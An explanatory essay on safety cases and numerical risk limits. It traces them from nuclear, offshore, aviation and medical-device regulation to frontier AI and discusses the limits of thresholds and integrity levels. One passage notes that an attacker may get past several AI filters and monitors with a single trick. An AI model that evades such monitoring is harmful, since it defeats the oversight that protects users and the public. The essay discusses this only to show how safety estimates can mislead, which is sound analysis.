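# Safety cases for AI systems: whether numerical thresholds and risk grades can certify safety

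## What a safety case is and what it is asked to show

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The company that builds or runs the system normally writes it, a regulator or another reviewer examines it, and someone with authority decides whether the system may go into service. Nuclear plants, oil platforms, railways, aircraft and some medical devices have safety cases. Since 2024 AI developers and governments have adopted the idea for AI models, whose failures engineers understand far less well. In all these fields, much of a safety case can depend on a number, such as the highest tolerable yearly chance of a fatal accident, or on a verdict such as "low risk".

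Unlike a file of test reports, a safety case includes an argument for the system's safety. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) write in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that a safety case has to be about outcomes. Even if a developer has followed a design standard and run the best available tests, there is no safety case until someone explains why a system built and tested that way is safe enough. The reviewer presumes that the system is unsafe until the writer shows otherwise.

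### The basic terms

A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk is the probability that a harm occurs, combined with its severity. A bag of morphine hanging above a hospital bed is a hazard, and the risk depends on how often patients receive the wrong dose and how much harm results. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses these definitions, which follow an international guide for people who write safety standards. McFadden, writing on the British nuclear industry, instead uses "risk" for the probability alone.

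The risk that remains after all the safeguards are in place is called residual risk, and someone has to accept or refuse it. The rule they apply is the acceptance criterion, which can be verbal or numerical. British safety law relies on a verbal one, "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which requires an operator to keep reducing a risk until the effort and expense of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A numerical criterion contains a threshold, a fixed value at which the verdict or the required safeguards change. A grade is one of a few ordered verdicts, such as low, high or critical, each covering a range of estimates. Grades therefore also have thresholds at the boundaries between them, even if nobody has written them down.

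Certification is a declaration, by a body others rely on, that a system meets a stated requirement. If the requirement is poor, the declaration can be true even though the system is dangerous.

### An invented case for an infusion pump

An infusion pump delivers a drug or another fluid into a patient at a controlled rate. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which clears such devices for sale, recommends that manufacturers submit a safety case with each new or modified pump. FDA's *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014) says the case should contain claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement about a property of the system or part of it. Evidence can be test data, analysis, observed facts or expert opinion. An argument explains why the evidence is enough to support the claim. The guidance also lists four hazards that every pump's case should address: delivery errors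 (too much, too little, too late), the wrong drug, contamination, and direct injury such as an electric shock.

Suppose a manufacturer writes a safety case for a pump. The pump and its figures are invented. The top claim is that the pump is acceptably safe for giving morphine to adult patients on a general hospital ward, with trained nurses operating it. The acceptance criterion is that the pump seriously injures a patient in fewer than one infusion in a million. The manufacturer argues that the pump is safe enough if each of the four hazards has been controlled and there are no others. This gives four sub-claims, each of which splits again.

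One branch of the safety case, for example, covers over-delivery, a type of delivery error. One cause of over-delivery is free flow, in which gravity pulls the drug down the tube regardless of the rate the nurse has set. FDA lists a broken valve and a pump placed much higher than the patient among the possible causes of free flow. The invented pump has a clamp that should pinch the tube shut when free flow begins, so the branch ends in the claim that the clamp fails less than once in 10,000 uses, where a "use" is an occasion when free flow begins and the clamp should close. The evidence for this claim is a report of bench tests on the clamp.

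The figure of 10,000 has a history. The manufacturer has given free flow a tenth of the total allowance, which comes to one serious injury in 10 million infusions. It estimates that free flow begins in one infusion in 500, and that one patient in five suffers serious injury if nothing stops it. The chance that an infusion ends in such an injury is then at most

1/500 × 1/10,000 × 1/5 = 1/25,000,000,

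which is inside the allowance. A clamp that failed once in 4,000 uses would only just exhaust it, and the manufacturer has rounded to something stricter. Engineers call the middle term a probability of failure on demand. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in a summary of their own method for building such arguments, give a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ as an example of what a claim may state, and that is the clamp's figure exactly.

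These numbers are of different kinds. Someone chose the one in a million at the top and the tenth given to free flow, and could have chosen differently. How often free flow begins in hospitals and how badly it hurts people are estimates, and a manufacturer may have little data on either. The limit on the clamp is calculated from those choices and estimates, with some rounding, so anything wrong with them also affects the limit. The numbers of closures and failures in the bench test are observations. A hospital might then turn the result into a grade. If it grades everything rarer than one in 10 million as "low", one in 25 million and one in 11 million would get the same grade.

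Other branches may contain no numbers. FDA allows arguments to be deterministic, probabilistic or qualitative, and its list of hazards includes a user who ignores warnings because the pump displays them so often. A manufacturer might address that hazard by redesigning the screen and running a trial in which nurses use it, without estimating the probability of the remaining error. That is reasonable for the branch, but the criterion at the top covers the whole pump, and nobody can calculate a total when some of its parts have no figure. The one-in-a-million figure therefore rests partly on judgement, even if the clamp's share of it looks exact.

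### Two notations

Safety cases for real systems have many layers of claims, and engineers draw them as diagrams so that a reviewer can follow one line of argument at a time. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) describes Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) as the most widely used notation for these diagrams and lists Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) among the alternatives. GSN, which began at the University of York in the early 1990s, differs mostly in vocabulary from CAE, which the consultancy Adelard developed.

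| Part of the case | In GSN | In CAE | In the invented pump case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top claim | Goal | Claim | The pump is acceptably safe for this use |
| Setting | Context | Text within the claim | Adults, morphine, general ward, trained nurses |
| Reasoning | Strategy | Argument | Take each of the four hazards in turn |
| Sub-claim | Goal | Claim | The clamp fails less than once in 10,000 uses |
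| Unsupported premise | Assumption | Claim marked as an assumption | There are no other hazards |
| Evidence | Solution | Evidence | Bench-test report |

In GSN, an arrow from a goal to the goals beneath it means that the lower goals, if true, are sufficient to establish the upper one. The diagram cannot contain loops, so no goal can support itself, even indirectly. CAE is a little looser. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* makes the argument element optional and lets a writer attach evidence directly to a claim where the intended readers will find the step obvious.

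Neither notation makes an argument sound. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) states that GSN only documents what an author asserts, and that the reader must judge whether the support is adequate. The standard defines an assumption as a statement deliberately left unsubstantiated, and GSN marks it with an oval labelled "A", which shows reviewers what to question. The standard's example is the assumption the pump case depends on most, that the analysts have identified all credible hazards. For pumps, however, FDA recommends a separate argument that the hazard analysis is complete, along with a justification of the manufacturer's chosen acceptability criteria.

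### From Windscale to Piper Alpha

Safety cases began in the British nuclear industry. Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation* describes how a fire at the Windscale plutonium works in 1957 led Parliament to pass the first Nuclear Installations Act and the government to set up an inspectorate. Feakins and colleagues date the first formal use of safety cases to 1965. The *Nuclear Installations Act 1965* consolidated the earlier legislation and still governs the licensing of nuclear sites. The present regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), attaches conditions to every licence. According to ONR guidance, these conditions require an operator to produce a safety case for any operation that may affect safety and to review its safety cases periodically.

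The oil industry adopted safety cases after explosion and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, a large production platform in the North Sea, on 6 July 1988, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen led the public inquiry and made 106 recommendations in his 1990 report. According to Drilling Contractor's *Drilling Ahead*, these included compulsory safety cases and the transfer of safety enforcement from the Department of Energy to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator. Speaking 25 years after the disaster, Cullen recalled the management failings: there was no procedure for handing over between shifts, training was poor, and workers often ignored the permit system meant to control dangerous work. Rules about valves or fire walls would not have addressed these failings.

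Under the 1992 regulations, the operator of each offshore installation must show that it has adequate systems for managing health and safety, and that it has reduced, or will reduce, the risks to people from major accidents to the lowest level that is reasonably practicable (HSE, *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992*, 1995). HSE assesses the safety case and decides whether to formally accept it. From the end of November 1995 it was unlawful to run an installation in British waters without an accepted safety case. Acceptance is a certification in the sense given above, and people relied on it. Offshore workers told researchers that they felt more confident now that installations had to have a safety case.

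In the same evaluation, managers at 21 companies mostly supported the new regime, and many found quantitative risk assessment useful for ranking risks and planning maintenance. Some, however, doubted its headline figures for potential loss of life. HSE reported evidence of a substantial reduction in risk offshore, but its study of that reduction used quantified risk data from a limited number of the safety cases, the same kind of figures those managers doubted. Accident statistics were possibly to follow later.

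### Who has to make the argument

*Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea* (Oil & Gas Journal, 1991) describes how, before Piper Alpha, inspectors enforced one set of rigid rules on every installation in the sector. Under this kind of regulation, called prescriptive, the regulator decides what makes a platform safe and writes the rules, and the operator complies. Under goal-setting regulation, the law sets the required result, and the operator must identify the hazards, choose the safeguards and demonstrate that they are good enough. A prescriptive rule for the infusion pump might require every pump to have a clamp of a specified design. A goal-setting rule would require the manufacturer to make the risk from free flow as low as reasonably practicable and to show that it has done so.

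Rules and safety cases both have drawbacks, which Buhl and colleagues discuss at length. Rules are usually public and clear-cut, so outsiders can check whether a company has followed them, and inspectors can treat all companies alike. But rules go out of date, and they give a company no reason to do more than they require. A safety case can fit an unusual design, and it gives the work to the people who know the system best. But it is long, technical and often confidential, and its approval depends on a reviewer's judgement, so a weak one may get through.

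Prescriptive and goal-setting regimes both use thresholds, but they differ in who sets them. A prescriptive regulator writes the number into the rule. In a goal-setting regime, the regulator may still fix the top-level limit, or the developer may propose it. When the developer proposes it, Buhl and colleagues want reviewers to assess the choice of limit as well as the evidence that it is met. The developer nearly always sets the lower-level numbers, such as the one for the clamp.

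### The step to AI

The idea reached frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) in 2024. Joshua Clymer and colleagues published a framework that year defining a safety case as a structured rationale that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues followed with a paper in October. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced models, made safety cases a research agenda that year and has since published sketches and templates for them. Feakins and colleagues note that two leading developers, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have written safety cases into their safety policies. They also complain that safety cases for AI tend to start once a model is finished, whereas an engineer would start with the design.

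Goal-setting is attractive for AI because nobody knows which precise rules would make a model safe, a handful of companies hold most of the expertise, and the technology changes faster than a rulebook could. But it is harder to apply to a model than to the pump. The pump's case covers one drug, one kind of ward and trained staff, whereas Buhl and colleagues sketch a case for a model that anyone with a free online account can use for whatever they like. Under their illustrative criterion, the risk is unacceptable if the probability of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths reaches 10⁻⁷ a year. The supporting argument is that the model falls below certain capability thresholds, levels of ability above which it could become dangerous. The evidence for this is test results, with no calculation like the one for the clamp. Buhl and colleagues do not claim that such a case would be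 sufficient.

A pass therefore leaves open whether meeting the limit shows that the risk is acceptable, and whether anyone can know that the system meets it. The clamp may fail less than once in 10,000 uses in every hospital in the country, but if nurses hang the pumps so high that free flow begins in one infusion in 50, rather than the one in 500 the manufacturer assumed, the calculated risk is four times the allowance. A machine can test the clamp by opening and closing it repeatedly on a bench. But a limit of 10⁻⁷ a year allows about one such event in 10 million years, and no record of a model's use will ever be long enough to confirm that by counting.

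## Where numerical safety limits come from

The maker of the hypothetical infusion pump chose its own limit, one serious injury in a million infusions. Regulators in older industries have also had to choose limits, and the histories of three of the best known are fairly well documented: the British limits on deaths from industrial work, civil aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, and the American safety goals for nuclear reactors. In all three cases, the regulators started from risks that people already faced.

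### Four British limits

HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) divides risks into three regions. A risk in the top region is unacceptable whatever its benefits, barring exceptional cases such as a rescue by the emergency services. A risk in the middle region is "tolerable", which means that people put up with it for the sake of jobs, electricity or some other benefit, provided that the operator assesses it properly and keeps it as low as reasonably practicable. A risk in the bottom region is "broadly acceptable", about as small as the risks people ignore in daily life. HSE adds that a tolerable risk need not be acceptable to everyone.

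| Who faces the risk | Limit per year | What the limit marks | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worker | 1 in 1,000 chance of death | Top of the tolerable region | HSE's earlier work on nuclear power stations |
| A member of the public | 1 in 10,000 chance of death | Top of the tolerable region | A tenth of the workers' limit |
| Either | 1 in 1,000,000 chance of death | Top of the broadly acceptable region | Comparison with everyday risks |
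| People near a major industrial site | 1 in 5,000 chance of an accident killing 50 or more | Top of the tolerable region | A ministerial decision about Canvey Island |

The one-in-a-million limit has the simplest justification. A person in Britain has about a 1 in 100 chance of dying in any given year, averaged over a lifetime, so an extra risk of one in a million raises that chance by one part in 10,000. HSE also points out that mains electricity kills people at roughly this rate and saves many more.

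Someone who spent 40 years at the workers' limit of 1 in 1,000 a year would have about a 4% chance of dying from the job. HSE describes this limit as the most that a substantial group of workers could just tolerate for a large part of their working lives. HSE set the limit ten times lower for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them "in the wider ...".

HSE says these upper limits "rarely bite", because it derived them for the activities that are hardest to control and most British industry does far better. In 1999/2000 the death rate was about 1 in 13,000 in farming, forestry and fishing and 1 in 21,000 in construction. Meeting the 1 in 1,000 limit therefore shows almost nothing about how a building firm compares with other building firms. HSE calls the figures guidelines for use with common sense. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues observe that industry uses HSE's document widely,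 and they criticise the results in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*.

Averages can also mislead at the lower limit. In the late 1990s, gas fires, explosions and carbon monoxide killed about 1 person in 1.5 million a year, which is inside the broadly acceptable region. HSE still took enforcement action over gas safety, partly because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks and putting their tenants, often young people, at greater risk than everyone else.

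### Why meeting the limit is not enough

An operator whose risk is below the upper limit must still meet the ALARP duty. The duty's test of gross disproportion comes from *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), which required an employer who omitted a precaution to prove that the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, far outweighed the risk. The operator must therefore take a precaution even if the sacrifice slightly outweighs the reduction in risk.

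Take an invented factory with 40 workers, each of whom runs a 1 in 2,000 yearly risk of death from the same type of machine. That is half the upper limit. A new set of guards would halve the risk again, and over 20 years it would prevent

40 × 1/4,000 × 20 = 0.2 deaths.

HSE used a value of about £1 million per death prevented, at 2001 prices, for comparisons like this. The figure comes from what people will pay for small reductions in risk, roughly £10 each to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of death. The guards are then worth about £200,000, ignoring any discount for benefits that arrive later. The factory must buy them if they cost £150,000, and very probably if they cost £300,000, but it could probably refuse at £5 million. HSE sets no fixed ratio at which a disproportion becomes gross, and says the size of the bias towards safety has to be argued case by case.

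Most employers never do this calculation. HSE expects them to follow recognised good practice as a minimum, whatever the estimated risk. If fitting a guard is good practice, the machine must have one, however briefly it runs and even if the employer says it cannot afford one. The duty still applies in the broadly acceptable region, although HSE would not usually press for further measures there.

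A figure above the limit can therefore be enough to reject a plant, but a figure below it doesn't settle whether the operator has done what the law requires. That depends on what else the operator could reasonably have done. To judge this, a reviewer has to know what the alternatives were and what they cost, which measurements of the existing plant can't show.

### Accidents that kill many people at once

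Limits on individual risk do not depend on how many people share the risk. A plant that exposes each of ten neighbours to a 1 in 100,000 chance of death gets the same result as one that exposes each of 10,000 neighbours to that chance. Regulators account for the number of people by plotting the frequency of accidents against the number of deaths, on a chart called an FN-curve. The analyst lists the possible accidents at a site and estimates how often each would happen and how many people it would kill. For every number N, the curve gives the total frequency of accidents with N or more deaths. If a regulator draws a limit line on the chart, a site passes when its whole curve lies below the line.

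HSE's fourth limit is one point on such a line. It originated at Canvey Island, on the Thames, where a large population lived around a group of hazardous installations. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and ministers decided that, after improvements, the risk was just tolerable. HSE used that judgement to set its limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for an accident killing 50 or more people. HSE warns that the criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not suit a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

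To turn the point into a line, someone has to choose a slope, and the slope expresses how averse to large accidents the regulator wants to be. One option is to require that an accident with ten times the deaths be ten times rarer. Starting from HSE's point, that gives a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year for accidents killing 1,000 or more. A more averse regulator might require such an accident to be a hundred times rarer, and the limit for 1,000 deaths would then be 1 in 2 million. The two answers differ by a factor of 20, and no fact about chemical plants can decide between them. (The illustrative AI criterion in the previous section, 10⁻⁷ a year for 1,000 deaths, is stricter than both.)

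American nuclear experts faced the same choice around 1980. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes several rival proposals. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises the NRC, wanted only a little aversion to large accidents and chose a coefficient of 1.2 for early deaths. With 1.2 as an exponent, one accident with 100 deaths counts as 100^1.2, or about 250, while a hundred accidents with one death each still count as 100. Two engineers at General Atomics, a reactor company, proposed two alternative limit lines. At a frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year, their "balanced" line allowed 100 eventual cancer deaths, and their "emphasized" line allowed 0.1. The same engineers therefore regarded limits a thousand times apart as defensible policies for the same reactors.

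### One in a billion flight hours

Aviation's best-known limit requires the average probability of a catastrophic failure condition to be on the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less. A failure condition is catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), traces the figure to the British aviation authority's work on Concorde in the 1960s.

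The British began with the existing rate of severe accidents, which they put at about one in a million flight hours. They roughly estimated that a tenth of those accidents came from hazards in the design of the aircraft's systems. A new aircraft, they reasoned, should have fewer than one such accident in 10 million hours. Checking that total meant analysing every hazard and adding up the results, which they found impractical. So they assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

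10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹.

Each factor is a round number. If an aircraft had 300 such conditions, all exactly at the limit, the total would be three times the target. The FAA treats the limit as approximate and can accept a calculated probability up to three times the limit as being "on the order of" it. The first two factors also involve a value judgement. By allowing new aircraft the same rate of system-related accidents as the old ones, the British in effect decided that the old rate was good enough.

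The American authorities adopted the reasoning in 1982, and FAA guidance still attaches conditions to the number. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable. A calculated 10⁻⁹ is not enough to comply if experience shows that the failure condition can happen. The figure covers only "statistically controllable" hazards, and the FAA says it is not a goal for the accident rate. This fits the remark by Feakins and colleagues that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions throughout their development, rather than because they don't crash during tests.

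The FAA does not use probabilities for some risks. Nobody can calculate how likely evacuation equipment is to fail to protect passengers, because evacuations vary too much, so the rules require specific design features or reliability tests instead. The FAA also considers it infeasible at present to quantify pilot errors.

European regulators nevertheless plan to apply the limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour to electric air taxis that carry passengers over cities, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness. The divisor of 100 used to set that limit came from an assumption about how many ways a large airliner can fail catastrophically, and a small electric aircraft may well have a different number.

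### From a tenth of one per cent to core damage

American law had required "adequate protection" from nuclear power since 1954, but Congress left the regulator to decide what that meant. Nobody had a method for calculating the overall risk from a plant until a large government study of reactor accidents appeared in 1975. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 led several bodies to press for an explicit safety goal, and in 1982 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a proposal for comment.

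The proposal began with two qualitative goals. Nuclear power should add no significant risk to any individual's life or health, and its risk to society should be no greater than that of competing ways to generate electricity. The NRC set the threshold for "significant" at 0.1% of the comparable risk from other causes. For people living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of their risk of death from all other accidents. For people within 50 miles, the risk of death from cancer caused by the plant should be at most 0.1% of the risk of death from cancer due to all other causes.

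According to HSE's 2001 document, accidents and other external causes killed about 1 person in 4,000 in the United Kingdom in 1999, and cancer killed about 1 in 390 in England and Wales. The rule would allow a thousandth of each risk, which is 1 in 4 million a year for prompt deaths and 1 in 390,000 a year for cancer deaths. The cancer allowance is about ten times larger only because cancer is the more common cause of death.

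To compare a plant with these limits, an analyst has to calculate how often the core would melt, how much radioactive material would escape, where it would go and how many people it would kill. The NRC considered these calculations very uncertain, especially those of the consequences, so it added a limit on the core melt itself. A large-scale melt should happen less than once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. Engineers now usually refer to core damage frequency instead of core melt frequency.

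The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade body, had already argued for this figure of 1 in 10,000 because an accident as serious as Three Mile Island should then happen no more than once in several decades across all the reactors the country expected to have. With 300 reactors, for example, there would be one in about 33 years. The advisory committee had proposed the same figure. It thought it would be hard to demonstrate with high confidence that a reactor did much better, so it also wanted a separate limit on the chance that a melted core would release a large amount of radioactive material. A limit on core melts alone would not have accounted for the strength of the containment building.

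The safety goals never became a regulation, although a later NRC paper says they influenced several regulatory actions, including the guidelines for deciding when to require improvements at existing plants. The NRC also left sabotage out of the goals because there was "no basis for measuring risk in these cases". It promised to do everything necessary to keep that risk very low, but did not say how low that was.

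### Choosing a limit and estimating a risk

The advisory committee's 1980 proposal separated setting the criteria, which it treated as mainly social and political work, from estimating a plant's risk, which it treated as technical work. The amount of risk is a matter of fact, even when nobody knows it, but deciding how much is acceptable requires a value judgement.

The rival nuclear proposals show how widely reasonable people can differ on the value judgement, a disagreement that more data on reactors would not have settled. Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute suggested an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for an individual's risk of death, about the risk of routine living, and a design target of 1 in 100 million. Proposals also differed on how much plants should spend to prevent each person-rem, a unit of total radiation dose across a population. The Atomic Industrial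 Forum would have required up to $100, and the NRC chose $1,000. By the Forum's conversion, these figures correspond to $1 million and $10 million per life saved.

This distinction is often hard to see in the finished limits. The limit of one in a billion flight hours depends on an estimate that systems cause a tenth of severe accidents, although it looks like a statement only of what society will accept. If the British had put that share at 30%, the same reasoning and the same attitude to risk would have given three in a billion. Canvey Island is the reverse case, in which ministers accepted a level of risk that analysts had estimated. If the analysts had overestimated it, the limit would permit more danger than the ministers had agreed to.

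A regulator can decide how much risk is acceptable and still not know whether a plant complies. When the NRC set its 0.1% figure, it stressed that the accompanying calculations would be uncertain, and it told its staff to use the numbers as an aid to professional judgement.

### What makes a limit usable

The British, aviation and nuclear limits rely on information and institutions that these industries had or could develop. Some of these are available for general-purpose AI models.

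Regulators used accident records both to choose a benchmark and to check the outcome. The benchmark can come from something other than the technology's own record. Concorde had no record when the British wrote its standard, and the NRC took its benchmark from ordinary accidents and cancers. A government could therefore apply a 0.1% rule to AI now. Checking the outcome would be harder. The FAA has kept the Concorde figures because long service has shown that aircraft designed under them are acceptably safe. There is no record from which to calculate a rate for AI catastrophes that kill thousands of people, and developers replace their models so often that any count would keep restarting. Records of smaller, more frequent harms, such as bad medical advice, could accumulate fast enough to be useful.

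The limits also need a countable unit of exposure, such as a flight hour, a reactor-year or a year at work. An AI company can count requests to a model on its own servers, but not requests to a model that people have downloaded. The variety of requests is a greater problem. One flight hour over the Atlantic is a fair guide to the next, but a million requests for recipes are a poor guide to one request from a person trying to make a weapon. A yearly limit avoids the need to count requests, but the risk in a given year still depends on who uses the model and for what.

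An aircraft has a fixed design, approved procedures and a list of failure conditions, so engineers can divide a risk allowance among its parts. For a general-purpose model, the boundary of the system is much less clear. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, explain that such a model's capabilities depend on the wording of the request, the tools connected to it and the surrounding software. They add that methods for anticipating misuse are immature and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. Deliberate misuse also resembles sabotage, which the NRC left out of its goals. A company that uses a model for one narrow task, with fixed tools and known staff, can draw a boundary, but the model's developer usually cannot draw one for all its users.

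Engineers calculate a risk as small as 10⁻⁹ per hour from data about components. They know roughly how often a valve sticks or a pump stops, and they can multiply the probabilities if the failures are independent. An AI model's learned weights do not divide into parts with known failure rates. Developers can test the filters and monitoring systems around the model separately, but an attacker may get past more than one with the same trick, so multiplying their failure rates could make the system look much safer than it is. Aviation has a milder form of this problem with complex software. Methods made for simpler systems may not cover such software, so the FAA and manufacturers add development assurance, a disciplined process for finding errors in requirements and design. Other industries grade the rigour of such processes by integrity level.

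Finally, someone must have the authority to set the limit. Ministers answerable to Parliament made the Canvey Island decision, and the NRC had authority from Congress and asked for public comment. There is no technical obstacle to creating such a body for AI. Recent AI laws define how severe a catastrophe must be, such as 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but legislatures have not yet set a maximum acceptable frequency.

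Regulators have sometimes set limits without estimating the probability of harm. HSE explains that for most hazardous substances, nobody could relate years of breathing them at work to a chance of disease. Where a substance had serious effects and no identifiable safe level, HSE took the job in which exposure was hardest to control and set the limit at the lowest level reasonably practicable there. Employers then had to keep exposure as far below the limit as they reasonably could. Developers can also apply capability thresholds to AI models without estimating the probability of harm. But their tests measure the hazard less directly than a dust reading in a workshop does, because the dust itself makes people ill, while the tests record a model's answers to a set of questions.

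## How integrity levels and risk matrices assign grades

A limit on deaths applies to a whole plant or activity, so engineers still have to work out how reliable each safeguard must be to meet it. In many industries they state the result as an integrity level, a grade for a safety function. The best-known scheme is IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) for safety systems with electrical, electronic or programmable parts. According to an overview by IEC (2022), it can apply to systems such as emergency shutdown systems, railway signals and medical devices, and the machinery, process and nuclear industries have their own versions.

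### From a hazard to a level

Engineers using IEC 61508 first analyze the hazards of the equipment and its ordinary controls to determine what a safety function must do. In one of IEC's examples, a valve must open within two seconds when the pressure in a vessel rises to 2.6 bar, because otherwise the vessel could rupture. The engineers then assess the risk to determine how reliable the function must be. They estimate how often the accident would happen without the function and divide that by the frequency they would tolerate. The result is the required risk reduction, which determines the safety integrity level (SIL).

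| SIL | Required risk reduction | Probability of failure on demand | Probability of dangerous failure per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The "on demand" column is for functions that the plant needs no more than once a year, such as an emergency shutdown. The hourly column is for functions in frequent or constant use. Its figures are 10,000 times smaller because the standard rounds a year to 10,000 hours, as the safety consultant Redmill explains in *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels*.

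In another of IEC's examples, an accident that kills one person would happen about once in 10 years without a safety function and about once in 800 years with it. The risk reduction factor is 800/10 = 80. The function must therefore fail on no more than one demand in 80, a probability of 0.0125, which is in the SIL 1 range. (A caption on the same slide places the factor of 80 in the SIL 2 band, which contradicts the slide's table.) If the engineers would tolerate the accident only once in 1,100 years, the factor would be 110 and the function would need SIL 2.

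Rounding can cause a small change of this kind. Suppose an electronic circuit closes the clamp in the invented infusion pump, and free flow begins less than once a year in each pump. The risk allowance required the clamp to fail no more than once in 4,000 uses, which is SIL 3. The manufacturer rounded this to less than once in 10,000, which is SIL 4, so the circuit's developers had to use the strictest methods in the standard.

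Engineers can also assign a level without calculating anything. Part 5 of the standard, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), illustrates several methods, including a risk graph, in which the answers to a few questions lead to a level, and a matrix of the hazardous event's severity and likelihood. A SIL 2 that a committee chose from such a matrix has the same failure range as one calculated from accident data.

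### Random and systematic failure

Random failures come from physical wear, as when valves corrode or electronic parts overheat. Nobody can predict when a particular part will fail, but a large population of parts fails at a fairly steady rate. Systematic failures come from faults in design or specification, and recur whenever the same conditions recur. All software failures are systematic, because software does not wear out. If the infusion pump's software misplaces the decimal point in any rate below 0.1, it will do so in every pump, every time, so a second identical pump will be no use as a backup.

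IEC cites an HSE study of 34 incidents involving control systems. HSE traced 44% mainly to the specification, 15% to design and implementation, and 6% to installation and commissioning. Nearly two-thirds of the incidents therefore resulted mainly from faults introduced before the systems entered service. Another 20% came from later changes. Data on how fast parts wear out would not have revealed these faults.

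The two kinds of failure are less distinct to the person operating the system. Short (2019), a retired railway engineer, writes in *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?* that an operator who doesn't know about a software fault can't predict when it will cause trouble, just as they can't predict when a component will break. Software therefore fails at some rate in a given pattern of use. But nobody can calculate that rate accurately from the design, and tests before release can confirm only that it is moderately low.

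Bishop (2005), in *SILs and Software*, recounts that HSE introduced safety integrity levels (SILs) in guidelines on programmable systems because people thought that systematic failures could not be treated as probabilities. IEC 61508 later attached failure rates to the levels. A SIL now refers both to a target failure rate for the whole safety function and to the set of methods that the function's software developers should use.

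Engineers can check hardware against its target failure rate using data on components, but software developers follow the methods set for their level instead. At SIL 1, these methods amount to sound basic engineering, including documented decisions, thorough testing and independent assessment, and each higher level adds rigour. A "SIL 3" rating on finished software is therefore a record of how people developed it, not a measurement of how often it fails.

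### Cars and aircraft

ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, has four automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), from A to D, with D the strictest. Analysts rank each hazardous situation by severity (how badly people would be hurt, from 1 to 3), exposure (how often or for how long drivers are in the situation, from 1 to 4) and controllability (how hard it would be for the driver to avoid the harm, from 1 to 3). They then add the ranks, as Krisper (2021) describes in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough. Each scale is roughly logarithmic, so adding the ranks is a crude way of multiplying the quantities they stand for.

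Suppose a fault matters only when a car is towing a trailer, and its severity and controllability both rank 3. Exposure ranks 2 if the situation arises a few times a year for most drivers, and 3 if it arises once a month or more for an average driver. An exposure rank of 2 gives a total of 3 + 2 + 3 = 8, or ASIL B, while a rank of 3 gives 9, or ASIL C. Krisper asks where the boundary lies (six times a year?) and whether "most" means 51% of drivers or 99%. Analysts may also rank exposure by the share of driving time instead of frequency, which can give a different rank for the same trailer.

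Aviation software also has levels. Under the 1992 standard DO-178B, a component's level depends on how much harm its failure could do, and level A is for software that could contribute to a catastrophe. The level determines how many development objectives the software team must meet and how independently people must check the work (Habli, Hawkins and Kelly, *Software safety*, 2010). The standard states that developing software to a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software", so engineers may not use the level in a safety calculation as they would a hardware failure rate. The limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour therefore applies to a failure condition that may involve software, but the software's level supplies no number for the calculation. DO-178B is clearer on this point than IEC 61508, which lists failure rates next to its levels.

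### Do higher levels mean fewer failures?

Redmill warns of an argument he found in the work of the engineers Hamilton and Rees. A customer requires a SIL 3 system, the developers follow the standard's process for SIL 3, and they conclude that they have built a SIL 3 system. This does not follow, because experts matched methods to levels by judgement, and a team can follow good methods carefully and still produce software that fails too often. In lecture notes at the University of Glasgow, Johnson calls the reasoning circular: engineers prescribe a process because they cannot measure the failure rate, but without that rate they can hardly tell whether the process worked.

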